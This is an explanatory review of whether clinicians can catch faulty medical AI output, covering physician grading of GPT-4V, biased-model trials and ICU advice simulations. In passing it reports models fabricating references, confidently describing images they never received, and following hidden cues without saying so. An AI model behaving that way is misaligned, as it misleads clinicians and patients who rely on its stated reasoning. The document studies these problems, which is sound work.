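One question involved light-near dissociation, in which the pupils react poorly to light but still constrict when the patient looks at something close. Several conditions cause this, including the Argyll Robertson pupil, a classic sign of syphilis in the nervous system. GPT-4V correctly chose a different condition but gave no sound reason for ruling out the Argyll Robertson pupil.

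This doesn't lower GPT-4V's score on a quiz, where it gets the same credit as a physician who could tell the two conditions apart. But a doctor with a real patient needs that reason to decide whether to test for syphilis.

Other faults were less clear-cut. In another case, GPT-4V correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis and cited several good pieces of evidence, but did not recognise that two skin lesions shown from different angles came from the same disease. On a third question, it counted three CT images when there were two. The 35.5% figure includes both trivial and serious errors, so it isn't a rate of dangerous reasoning.

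### Grading with the answer key

The physicians could see the journal's official answer and explanation when they graded GPT-4V's responses, which makes the study an audit. In live review, a physician would have had only the image, the model's text and their own knowledge, and could easily have approved the malignant syphilis response because its diagnosis was correct and its evidence was mostly good.

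Only one physician graded each question in the main analysis. To check the grades, Jin and colleagues had additional physicians grade the 34 questions in general internal medicine. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement),

which is 0 when two graders agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.70 for the reasoning, 0.56 for the medical knowledge and 0.47 for the image description. Agreement was therefore weakest on the section where the physicians found most of the faults.

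Suppose two physicians each flag 30% of image descriptions. They would agree on 58% of the descriptions by chance, and on about 78% with a kappa of 0.47. Each would then flag only about 63% of the descriptions that the other flagged. The overall rate of faults could still be about right, because disagreements in the two directions partly cancel out, but a single physician's verdict on a single response is not very reliable.

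Medical educators have the same trouble with human trainees. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) reviews the tools that teachers use to score the reasoning in students' notes. One tool, IDEA, had reliabilities of 0.53 to 0.64 on a related measure, and a redesigned version reached 0.84. Better grading criteria might therefore improve agreement on model rationales too.

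### When the model outperforms its reviewer

Jin and colleagues also ranked the nine physicians by their accuracy on the questions and by the share of hidden flaws they found. The two rankings were very similar, with a Spearman correlation of 0.917. Spearman's formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ n(n² − 1),

where d is the difference between a person's two ranks and n is the number of people. If nobody tied, the squared differences for these nine physicians added up to only 10, when opposite rankings would have given 240.

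A physician who misreads a scan may not notice that the model has misread it too. If this explains the correlation, it is worrying, because the official explanations should have helped the weaker physicians catch up and apparently did not help enough. Review would then also be least reliable in fields where a hospital's own doctors are weak, which is where the hospital might most want the model.

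The correlation is based on only nine physicians, though. Its rough 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 0.98, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the true relationship could be much weaker. Some physicians had only 13 questions, where a single answer changes the accuracy by almost 8 percentage points. A more serious problem is that each physician graded a different set of responses, so GPT-4V may have made more mistakes in the specialties whose questions the physicians found easy. Careful people may also do better at both tasks, regardless of their knowledge. And nobody established how many flaws there really were, so a physician who reported more flaws may have been better at detecting real ones or just more prone to false alarms. Having all nine physicians grade the same responses, some with known faults, would separate these explanations.

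The study's other counts allow a rough estimate of how well these physicians would have caught wrong answers by flagging every answer that differed from their own. The physicians answered 46 questions wrongly from memory, and GPT-4V got 36 of those right. They would therefore have flagged at least 28 of GPT-4V's 38 wrong answers (74%), but also 36 of its 169 right ones (21%). Replacing every flagged answer with the physician's would have lowered accuracy from 81.6% to 77.8%.

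With time to consult references, the same physicians would have flagged at least 35 of the 38 wrong answers (92%) and only 7 of the right ones (4%), raising accuracy to 95.2%. Without references, their review would have lowered accuracy. Both estimates are probably optimistic for live review, because the physicians chose their answers before seeing GPT-4V's and so could not defer to them.

On one question, GPT-4V correctly identified tongue ulcers as a rare complication of giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries. The physicians got this question wrong even with references, so as reviewers they might well have overruled the model's correct answer.

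A reviewer who knows less than the model can still check some of its claims. Finding a fake reference, for example, takes patience but little knowledge of the field. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* reports that GPT-5 scored 78.3% on 203 orthopaedic exam questions, above the average for final-year residents. The researchers looked up the references in 88 of its responses and found that some were fabricated or misrepresented in 22 of 44 wrong answers and 7 of 44 right ones.

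Another approach is to give reviewers a second model's criticism. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* (Shin, Park and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists graded 1,200 chatbot answers about radiology reports without seeing an AI judge's grades. Where the grades differed, the radiologists and a senior colleague read the judge's reasons and decided whether it had identified something the radiologists had overlooked. The judge's grades matched the final grades 90.5% of the time. That figure may overstate the judge's accuracy, because the panel read its reasons before settling the final grades and could have accepted a plausible but wrong argument.

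### Whether the written reasons produced the answer

GPT-4V may answer correctly but describe the image wrongly for several reasons. It may have made a slip that didn't affect the answer, such as miscounting the scans. It may have used the right part of the image but described it badly. Or it may have picked the answer from the text and options alone, then produced a description to match. The decision is unsound only if the model ignored the image, and the physicians' grades can't show whether it did.

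The simplest test is to ask the question again without the image. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) did this with later models on 743 NEJM questions in *The Illusion of Readiness*. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6%, so it could answer most of the questions from the text. They then tested 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. GPT-5 still got 37.7% right without it, when guessing would give 20%.

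The wrong options partly explain this result. When Gu and colleagues replaced all four with irrelevant ones from other questions, GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell to 20%. The original options had contained clues to the answer, a textual version of the shortcuts that image classifiers learn. With the image, the same change raised accuracy from 66.3% to 90.9%, because the model could then easily rule out the irrelevant options.

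Gu and colleagues also replaced the images in 40 questions with ones that matched a wrong option, making that option the correct answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They read the drop as a sign that the model relied on memorised pairings of images and answers, though they acknowledge that the new images may have been harder. The result is better evidence that GPT-5 used the images some of the time, because the text had not changed and a model that ignored the images would have kept its old answers and scored close to zero.

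Vision-language models can answer questions about an image without mentioning that it is missing. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked several leading models about images without supplying them, and on average the models confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time. On six benchmarks, four models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without any images. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on chest X-ray questions. It outperformed radiologists by more than 10% on average, and some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

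Asadi and colleagues then removed every question that any of three models could answer without the image, which left about a quarter of each benchmark they cleaned. GPT-5.1's score on microscopy questions fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. The drop probably overstates the model's weakness. The filter also removed questions that models got right by luck or because they were easy, and 15.4% is below the 20% that random guessing would give on five options.

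A physician who can see the image can catch an invented description that doesn't match it, which may account for some of the 27.2% of GPT-4V's correct answers that had a faulty description. But a model that has inferred the disease from the text can describe how that disease usually looks. That description will often fit the image, and physicians would then grade it as correct. The 27.2% could therefore include sound decisions with clumsy descriptions and miss decisions made without using the image.

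A model can also make a correct observation and still give the wrong answer. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) describes a case in which GPT-5 correctly noticed that a patient's collarbone was raised, a sign of dislocation in the joint at the top of the shoulder, but diagnosed a different dislocation.

Research on written reasoning in general gives more reason for caution. The hint experiments by Afolabi and colleagues showed that a model can follow a planted cue without mentioning it. Their models hardly responded to a subtler cue, in which the correct answer to every example question was option B, so the problem depends on the cue. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced one of 12 open-weight reasoning models, which write a long working text before their answer. In 55.4% of cases only the working text acknowledged the hint, and in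 11.8% neither the working text nor the answer did. A reviewer who read only the final answer would have missed the hint in about two-thirds of cases.

Asking a model for its reasons can also change its answer. Gu and colleagues found that step-by-step prompting lowered the accuracy of most models on medical image questions, and *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (2026) reports the same pattern across several clinical benchmarks. So a physician who grades a model's rationale may be grading a different decision from the one the model would have made if it hadn't been asked to explain.

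*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It scored ten models on both diagnosis and reasoning, and the two scores differed by less than 3 points in all 3,033 combinations of case and model. The paper concludes that this rules out superficial pattern-matching. The small differences are good evidence that right diagnoses with badly written reasons were uncommon on those cases. But the reasoning score measured how well the text matched an expert panel's reasoning, so a model that reached a diagnosis by a shortcut could still score well by reproducing the standard argument for it.

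Jiang and colleagues say such scores measure "expressed" reasoning. They found only one clinical study that tested whether the stated steps caused the answer, and it used multiple-choice questions. For now, a flawed rationale is best treated as a reason to investigate, like the disputed rules in the intensive-care model. Removing or swapping the image can then show whether the decision depended on it.

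### Physicians grade newer models

In *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination*, Miki, Hirano and colleagues (2026) combined physician grading with both of these tests. They used 94 questions from the 2025 exam. Only members of the Japan Radiological Society can access these questions, so the models are less likely to have seen them in training. Two radiologists rated how well each response described the image, from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written it. They agreed more closely than Jin and colleagues' graders, with a weighted kappa of 0.65.

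The table shows the results for three models from November 2025. A poor description is one with an average rating of 2.5 or less. The last column is the number of poor descriptions minus the number of wrong answers. This is the minimum number of right answers with poor descriptions, since it assumes that every wrong answer also had one.

| Model | Correct with the right images | Correct with no images | Correct with another question's images | Poor descriptions | Correct answers with a poor description |
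|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83 | 72 | 65 | 13 | At least 2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 75 | 73 | 69 | 34 | At least 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75 | 76 | 71 | 27 | At least 8 |

GPT-5.1 had the same fault as GPT-4V, with poor descriptions accompanying at least a fifth of its correct answers. The image tests help explain this. GPT-5.1 lost only two correct answers without the images and six with the wrong ones, so it was answering mainly from the text. Gemini 3 Pro lost 11 without the images and 18 with the wrong ones, and it gave far fewer poor descriptions. For these two models, the physicians' ratings agree with the image tests. Claude Opus 4.5 did no better with images on this exam, but it gained significantly from them on the full set of 327 questions from four years.

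In one question, a pregnant woman had a cyst on her left ovary with a nodule in its wall that looked like cancer. All the models chose the correct diagnosis, a benign endometriotic cyst. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 never mentioned the nodule, and GPT-5.1 put the cyst on the wrong side. Gemini 3 Pro explained why the nodule was probably harmless, citing its smooth margin, its appearance on a diffusion scan and the pregnancy. All the models received the same accuracy score for the question, but a radiologist who read the responses next to the scan could see which model had addressed the possibility of cancer.

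Miki and colleagues warn that a high rating doesn't prove that a model read the image, because a description inferred from the text may be correct by chance. Across all the models they tested, 43% of the poor descriptions were of a lesion that wasn't there.

In *Diagnostic Accuracy and Fine-Grained Image-Interpretation Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used narrower questions. Two radiologists checked the reasoning text of five models on 198 image questions, some of them from the NEJM quiz. Almost every response named the right type of scan and part of the body. The models identified the abnormality in 68.2% to 88.4% of responses. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest rate, and GPT-5.2 was at 76.8%. GPT-5.2 gave the right location more often (89.9%), which suggests that it sometimes pointed to the right place but misread what was there. Liu and colleagues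 do not report how often the models answered correctly after failing to identify the abnormality.

In a blind check of 200 responses, the two radiologists agreed at least 97.5% of the time on each item. Reviewers can agree much more easily on whether a text mentions a lesion than on whether its reasoning is sound. But a checklist like this would have passed GPT-4V's answer about the pupil, where the fault was a missing argument.

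Broader grading can catch faults of that kind. In *MedGuideX* (2026), two physicians compared the rationales of GPT-5 and a small model trained on clinical guidelines, on 30 cases that both models had diagnosed correctly. They rated the rationales about equally clear but judged the small model's reasoning better in substance. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026) had experts check responses from Gemini, GPT and Claude against detailed criteria. All three models met every criterion for style but only 28.5% to 42.3% of those for reasoning. According to Jiang and colleagues, the test used five deliberately difficult scenarios, so these rates are weak evidence about routine cases. They do show that a well-written response can lack most of the reasoning an expert wants, which a hurried reviewer could easily miss.

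## Clinicians given a deliberately biased diagnostic model

Clinicians at work have to judge a model's output without an answer key, unlike the physicians who graded GPT-4V. Regulators have hoped that explanations will help, and the US Food and Drug Administration has called on developers to make a model's logic transparent so that clinicians can review it. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this idea in a randomized experiment published in *JAMA* in December 2023. They built faults into the models, so they knew in advance what a good reviewer should catch.

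### How the researchers built in a bias

The participants were 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states. In an online survey, they read up to nine vignettes, written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each vignette included the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. Participants made three assessments per vignette, judging how likely each of these common causes was: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways.

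The first two vignettes came without model predictions and measured the clinicians' own accuracy. The next six came with predictions, three from a standard model and three from a biased one. According to The Hospitalist, the ninth came with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

The trial's registration, reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, describes three biased models. One always gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. Another always gave patients with a body mass index of 30 or more a high likelihood of heart failure. The third always gave a high likelihood of COPD when the X-ray had gone through a particular image filter, a bias similar to the scanner quirks that skewed the predictions of real X-ray networks. Each participant saw only one of these biases, and the standard model supplied the predictions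 for the other two diagnoses.

The researchers showed heatmaps along with the predictions to about half of the participants, chosen at random. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows two of these heatmaps. For a patient with pneumonia, the standard model's heatmap marked part of the lung. The biased pneumonia model had actually been trained to predict age, and its heatmap marked the collarbones, chest bones and spine, where low bone density is a sign of old age.

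That second heatmap was faithful but implausible, which should have given an expert the best chance of catching the shortcut. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the heatmaps to be obvious and expected participants to notice that the model was misbehaving.

### How much accuracy the clinicians lost

| What the clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from baseline, in points (95% interval) |
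|---|---|---|
| No model | 73.0% | – |
| Standard predictions | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard predictions with heatmaps | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased predictions | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased predictions with heatmaps | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

When the model's predictions were biased, heatmaps raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2). The heatmaps could have slightly reduced accuracy or somewhat improved it. But the interval excludes the full 11.3 points that clinicians would have recovered by ignoring the biased predictions.

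Even the 2.3-point gain may be unrelated to clinicians spotting the bias. Heatmaps were also associated with a 1.5-point gain when the predictions were sound, and the study can't distinguish between gains that small.

Clinicians lost accuracy mainly by diagnosing conditions that patients didn't have, as expected, since all three biased models erred in that direction. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about models that miss disease in a particular group. Jenna Wiens, one of the study's senior authors, gives the example of a model that rates women's risk of heart failure too low because it was trained on records in which doctors underdiagnosed the condition in women. Clinicians might find a missed diagnosis harder to notice than a false one, or easier to correct, and this study doesn't show which.

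### Why pointing at the wrong anatomy didn't help

AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 66.7% of participants did not know that AI models could be systematically biased by patient demographics, and that only 31.6% had used decision-support tools before. Healthcare Dive lists other reasons the researchers suggested. Clinicians may need more training with explanations, and pictures may be a poor way to show what a model is doing, in which case text might work better.

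To benefit from such a heatmap, a clinician has to look at it, know that the coloured areas are supposed to have driven the prediction, and realise that bones are irrelevant to diagnosing pneumonia. They then have to set the prediction aside and diagnose the patient unaided, and these clinicians' unaided diagnoses were wrong 27% of the time. The results don't show which step failed. Researchers have since used eye-tracking to check whether doctors look at explanations at all.

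The heatmap also shows which areas of the image affected the model's score, but not how. Someone who sees a highlighted collarbone would have to guess that the model was measuring bone density to estimate age. It would be easier to dismiss the colours as noise and still accept the score. A sentence such as "this score is high because the patient is 84" would have been much clearer, although some clinicians might have found it persuasive, since old people do get pneumonia more often.

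A model can reach a correct diagnosis for a bad reason. Some patients over 80 with respiratory failure do have pneumonia, and the biased model would be right about them by luck. So the heatmap gives a clinician grounds to ignore the score, but not to conclude that the patient doesn't have pneumonia.

The study has the usual weaknesses of an online survey, and its participants were younger than the average clinician. Radiologists, who read X-rays routinely, might have understood the heatmaps better. Rohan Khera and colleagues at Yale argued in an accompanying editorial that time pressure would probably make such errors worse in practice. But clinicians may be more careful with a real patient than in a survey.

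### Spotting one wrong diagnosis and spotting a pattern

Clinicians need different evidence to reject a wrong diagnosis than to discover a bias. Suppose a model gives a high pneumonia score to an 84-year-old with clear lungs and no fever. A clinician can use the patient's record to reject that score without knowing how the model works. To discover that the model treats old age as a sign of pneumonia, the clinician would have to compare its scores for several old and young patients, preferably knowing each patient's true diagnosis.

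The participants had almost no chance to make that comparison. They saw 18 predictions, three for each of six vignettes, and only three came from the biased model. If half of all patients over 80 with respiratory failure have pneumonia (an invented figure), even a perfect model would give three of them in a row a high score one time in eight. The 11-point loss is therefore evidence that clinicians accept wrong diagnoses in single patients, but it doesn't show how well they would recognise a bias after months of using the model.

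More experience might not be enough, though. In the *Doctors vs. Algorithms* experiments, participants saw an AI's classification of each patient and what happened when the patient did or did not get a treatment. Physicians struggled to learn from outcomes that contradicted the AI. The researchers had not told them whether anyone had validated the system, and think participants probably assumed it was free of errors. An auditor who sorted the pneumonia model's scores by age would find its bias almost immediately.

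### Wrong antidepressants for invented patients

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) told participants that every recommendation came from a different model, so that they could not learn a pattern and had to judge each one on the patient's details. The participants, 220 American clinicians who prescribe antidepressants (89% of them psychiatrists), chose drugs for five invented patients, who reappeared under new names and ages. Five experts had scored 24 drugs for each patient as a poor choice (0), a fair one (0.5) or the best (1).

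Each clinician saw five cases without a recommendation and 12 with one. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves, eight good and four bad. Each bad one listed five drugs, with a drug that the experts had scored 0 at the top and the reasonable alternatives below it. For example, one recommended venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease from high blood pressure, although guidelines disfavour it for such patients.

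The recommendations came with one of four kinds of explanation:

- no explanation;
- a placebo, which said only that the recommendation used the patient's diagnosis codes;
- a feature-based explanation, which named four details of the patient's history that had supposedly contributed;
- relevant rules of thumb from two experts, such as favouring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia.

Without a recommendation, the clinicians' average score was 0.357. Good recommendations raised it to 0.384, which was not a significant change, and bad ones lowered it significantly, to 0.299. With bad recommendations, the average was 0.298 with no explanation, 0.311 with the placebo, 0.327 with the rules of thumb and 0.262 with the feature-based explanation. Only the last was significantly below the score without a recommendation.

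Jacobs and colleagues conclude that explanations were not enough to protect clinicians from bad recommendations, which is safer than concluding that the feature-based explanation made bad advice more harmful. The gap between bad advice with that explanation and bad advice with no explanation was 0.036, and the two 95% intervals overlap widely (0.214 to 0.310 and 0.250 to 0.345).

Clinicians who described themselves as extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who were not familiar with it at all. Accuracy fell slightly as familiarity rose, so the most sceptical clinicians did no better than the rest. Because two-thirds of the recommendations were the experts' top choice, a clinician who dismissed nearly all of them was rejecting mostly good advice.

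The correct answers are less certain here than in a diagnostic study. An average of 0.357 is worse than picking a "fair" drug every time, which is surprising for a group made up mostly of psychiatrists. Some of the choices counted as errors may have been reasonable disagreements with the five experts.

### Shuffled explanations for insulin doses

In an experiment on insulin dosing, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) spoiled the model's explanation instead of its recommendation. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes the system they had built, which recommends a dose and lists the ten factors that influenced it most. Three specialists had repeatedly corrected the explanation method until its lists agreed with medical knowledge.

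Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 patients, first alone, then with the recommended dose and finally with the dose and the explanation. Their average distance from an expert panel's dose fell from 1.14 units to 1.01 and then 0.89. With the explanation, they were significantly more accurate than when working alone, but not significantly more accurate than with the recommended dose only. Confidence rose at both steps, from 7.18 out of 10 to 7.79 and then 8.49. The four junior clinicians accounted for most of the improvement in accuracy.

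For ten more cases, the researchers shuffled the explanations so that each factor appeared with another factor's effect. Experts checked that none of the shuffled explanations made medical sense, and nobody warned the clinicians. The system's benefit shrank and sometimes reversed, most clearly for the junior clinicians.

So the clinicians responded to the content of an explanation, and not just to having one. But the result doesn't show whether they could catch a fault. The benefit score combines accuracy with confidence, and a clinician who noticed that the explanation was nonsense should have lost confidence. The score could therefore fall because the explanation fooled the clinicians or because they noticed the fault and became less confident. The recommended doses had not changed, so distrusting them may have been a mistake. With eight clinicians and ten cases, the experiment is too small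 to settle much.

### Explanations can make all advice more persuasive

Other research is consistent with these experiments. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, reports that incorrect advice lowered clinicians' performance in nine of the ten studies that tested it. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes that almost all types of explanation change how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, but don't necessarily make clinicians better at telling right advice from wrong.

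In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions alone and then with a language model's help, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the physicians had been wrong and the model was right, they switched to its answer 34% of the time if it had no supporting citation and 77% if it had one. When they had been right and the model was wrong, they gave up their own answer 8% of the time without a citation and 65% with one.

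Citations therefore made physicians much more likely to accept the model's answer, whether or not it was right. The gap between how often they accepted right and wrong advice narrowed from 26 points to 12. Wrong answers that a citation supports may also be more believable even without the citation, so citations may not explain all of the increase in accepted wrong answers.

By contrast, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes a study in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. Expertise may also matter. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* summarises experiments on skin conditions by Xu and colleagues, in which explanations increased automation bias among laypeople, while experienced primary care physicians were less influenced by wrong advice.

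Clinicians' preferences are a poor guide to whether explanations protect them. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians, 88% of whom agreed that it was important for an AI to explain its diagnosis. But across all the explanation methods tested, half of the participants trusted false diagnoses.

### Withholding doubtful predictions

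If clinicians can't reliably reject wrong predictions, a system could hide the ones most likely to be wrong, which engineers call selective prediction. They often estimate its benefits with simulations that assume a clinician who gets no prediction will decide as if the model did not exist. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in nine states.

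The researchers used 45 real cases of respiratory failure and a model that predicted the same three diagnoses, for a total of 135 predictions. The model was 75% accurate overall. They picked out 28 predictions that were only 10% accurate, and the remaining 107 were 91% accurate. Each clinician diagnosed three patients alone and then six with the model. One group saw every prediction. For the other group, the survey replaced the 28 doubtful predictions with the message "the model defers to you". Clinicians in that group first had to confirm they understood that this message did not indicate whether the patient had the diagnosis.

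The table covers only the diagnoses for which the model had a doubtful prediction, and the corresponding treatments.

| | No model | Doubtful predictions shown | Doubtful predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnostic decisions | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Absent conditions diagnosed | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Present conditions missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
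| Unneeded treatments chosen | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the doubtful predictions restored most of the lost diagnostic accuracy and prevented the extra false diagnoses. But clinicians missed more conditions (46% against 39%) and more needed treatments (42% against 31%) than they did without a model. Only the increase in missed treatments was statistically significant. For patients who had the condition, hiding a mostly wrong prediction worked no better than showing it.

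Jabbour and colleagues suggest several reasons. Clinicians may have read the message as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed that it did not mean this. The predictions that remained visible may also have drawn their attention. If the model gives a high score for heart failure and no score for pneumonia, the clinician already has an explanation for the patient's breathlessness and may stop looking. Finally, the message may have made cases seem harder and pushed clinicians into slower, more error-prone reasoning, but the average difficulty rating rose only from 1.17 to 1.27.

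The wrong predictions seemed to reduce diagnostic accuracy more among nurse practitioners and physician assistants (by 21 points) than among physicians (by 6 points). The study was too small to test that difference, but it matters to any hospital deciding who should review a model's output.

The results also give a rough estimate of how well clinicians review predictions they can see. The doubtful predictions were right 10% of the time, and the clinicians who saw them were right 56% of the time, so they must have rejected between 51% and 62% of the wrong ones. Clinicians who had not seen the predictions would have contradicted between 62% and 73% of the wrong ones, so seeing a prediction first made clinicians worse at catching errors. By the same reasoning, clinicians who saw the mostly right predictions rejected between about 5% and 15% of the correct ones.

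Part of the difficulty is that the model and the clinicians tended to misdiagnose the same patients. Without help, the clinicians correctly made 80% of the diagnoses that the model mostly got right, but only 66% of those it mostly got wrong. A reviewer's average accuracy will therefore overstate how well they can correct a model's mistakes.

Real systems would also be worse at choosing which predictions to hide. The researchers selected the 28 predictions by hand, knowing the right answers, while a hospital's software would have to rely on signs such as the model's uncertainty. Hiding uncertain predictions would not have caught the errors of the biased pneumonia model, which gave every patient over 80 a high score. Hiding predictions for the kinds of patient the model had often misjudged could have caught them, but only if somebody had already checked the model's accuracy by age.

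## Intensive-care physicians respond to unsafe and weak sepsis advice

A false diagnosis of pneumonia in an 84-year-old can look much like a true one, but a dangerous drug dose should be easier to recognise, at least for a doctor who prescribes the drug every week and has just examined the patient. The AI Clinician's developers at Imperial College London tested this in a simulated ward.

### A simulated ward with invented advice

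Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, asked 38 intensive-care physicians to each treat six patients with sepsis, in 228 trials. Each patient was a mannequin that the physician could examine, with a vital-signs monitor, a paper chart and a handover note. A researcher played the nurse and gave only scripted answers.

After examining the patient, the physician chose hourly doses of fluid and of noradrenaline, a common vasopressor, and could ask for a senior colleague's opinion. A screen then showed the AI's recommended doses. The physician could change the prescription and ask for a senior opinion again. Finally, the physician said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out automatically. This question separated doses the physician merely disagreed with from doses that seemed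 dangerous.

The researchers had invented all the recommendations. Each physician received four safe ones and two unsafe ones, for a total of 152 safe and 76 unsafe. The unsafe ones were extreme overdoses or underdoses, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves and high blood pressure. In a pilot, doctors agreed with the safe and unsafe labels 93% of the time. The advice for the first patient was always safe, to build some trust. But the researchers told the physicians that nobody had yet tested the system on current patients, which may have made them more cautious.

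### Stopping advice and asking for help

The physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (95% interval 75% to 91%) and 29% of the safe ones. They let 13 unsafe recommendations through, but asked for a senior opinion for seven of these. Counting those seven as stopped raises the share of unsafe recommendations stopped to 92%.

The paper's abstract describes the 92% as rejections and compares it with 29% for safe advice. The comparison is uneven because only the 92% includes requests for help. Physicians asked for senior help after 36% of safe recommendations, so counting those requests would raise the figure for safe advice to between 36% and 65%.

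Many of the requests for a senior opinion also had little to do with the AI, since physicians wanted one in 40% of trials before seeing any advice. Unsafe advice raised this share to 57%. Festor and colleagues reasonably assume that a senior colleague would most likely have rejected the unsafe dose, although the senior physicians in the study failed to reject about one in six such doses.

Junior physicians asked for help much more often than senior ones (70% against 28%). As a result, the two groups were about equally likely to either stop an unsafe dose or ask for help with it (94% for juniors and 91% for seniors). The juniors' figure depends on having somebody to ask, and that person may be hard to find at night.

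In one of the two unsafe trials, the nurse then made three scripted attempts to persuade the physician to accept the recommendation. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, accepted an unsafe dose they had stopped a minute earlier.

### How far the doses moved

Physicians could stop an unsafe recommendation and still let it influence their own prescription. They changed their doses after seeing the advice in 46% of all trials. Vasopressor doses shifted by 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute on average after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. But fluid doses shifted less after unsafe advice, by 40 ml an hour compared with 80 after safe advice.

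The researchers measured the influence of the advice as

(final dose − first dose) ÷ (recommended dose − first dose),

which is 0 for a physician who ignores the advice and 1 for one who adopts it. This score did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. Suppose a physician starts at 0.10 and moves a fifth of the way towards any recommendation. A safe recommendation of 0.15 would raise the dose to 0.11, and an unsafe one of 0.50 would raise it to 0.18. The influence is the same in both cases, but the unsafe advice moves the dose eight times as far.

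The physicians most influenced by unsafe advice also tended to ask for a second opinion, so a senior colleague might have corrected some of these doses. But a hospital that logged only whether physicians accepted or stopped the advice would miss its influence on doses.

### What the physicians looked at

All the physicians wore eye-tracking glasses, which recorded usable gaze data for 19 of them. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) counted fixations, the moments when a person's gaze rests on one spot. The AI screen drew an average of 962 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe.

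The screen also showed four explanations. They covered how much better the recommended doses scored than the alternatives, how the doses would change the patient's risk of death, which five measurements mattered most, and which three past cases had most influenced the recommendation. The explanations drew an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice. This difference was not significant, but the study was too small to rule out a real increase of that size.

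The physicians had little to gain from studying the explanations, because each case had the same explanations whether its recommended doses were safe or unsafe. The researchers kept them the same to avoid varying two things at once. The experiment therefore tested whether physicians turn to explanations when advice looks wrong, but not whether an explanation that exposed the fault would have helped them.

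Physicians did not look back at the monitor, the chart or the patient significantly more often after unsafe advice. They had just examined the patient and chosen a dose, so they probably judged the recommendation against what they already expected.

The same group had found little benefit from explanations in an earlier experiment with written cases. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) compared the prescriptions of 86 intensive-care doctors with and without advice. An AI's suggested doses moved fluid prescriptions by 90 ml an hour. Adding a list of the most important measurements left the effect at 85 ml an hour, even though several doctors commented that the listed measurements made no physiological sense.

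### When unsafe advice is rare

A third of the recommendations in the simulated ward were unsafe. Any system that a hospital would consider using should be far safer than that, and this changes what a stopped recommendation means. If p is the share of recommendations that are unsafe, s is the reviewer's sensitivity and f is the false-alarm rate, then the share of stopped recommendations that are really unsafe is

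ps ÷ (ps + (1 − p)f).

If 1% of recommendations were unsafe and physicians performed as they did in the simulation, they would stop 83 of the 100 unsafe recommendations in every 10,000. They would also stop 2,871 of the 9,900 safe ones. About 3% of the stopped recommendations would be unsafe, compared with 59% in the simulation.

A real system might make unsafe recommendations somewhat more often. The simulation's definition of an unsafe dose came from the developers' earlier list of hazards. Festor and colleagues found that the original AI Clinician would have made a hazardous choice, as defined by that list, at 2% of decision points. At that rate, about 6% of stopped recommendations would be unsafe.

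A physician who used such a system for months would stop nearly three in ten recommendations and might never learn that almost all of the stopped ones were safe. But if the physician or the hospital came to see most of these stops as wasted effort, the physician would probably start letting more advice through.

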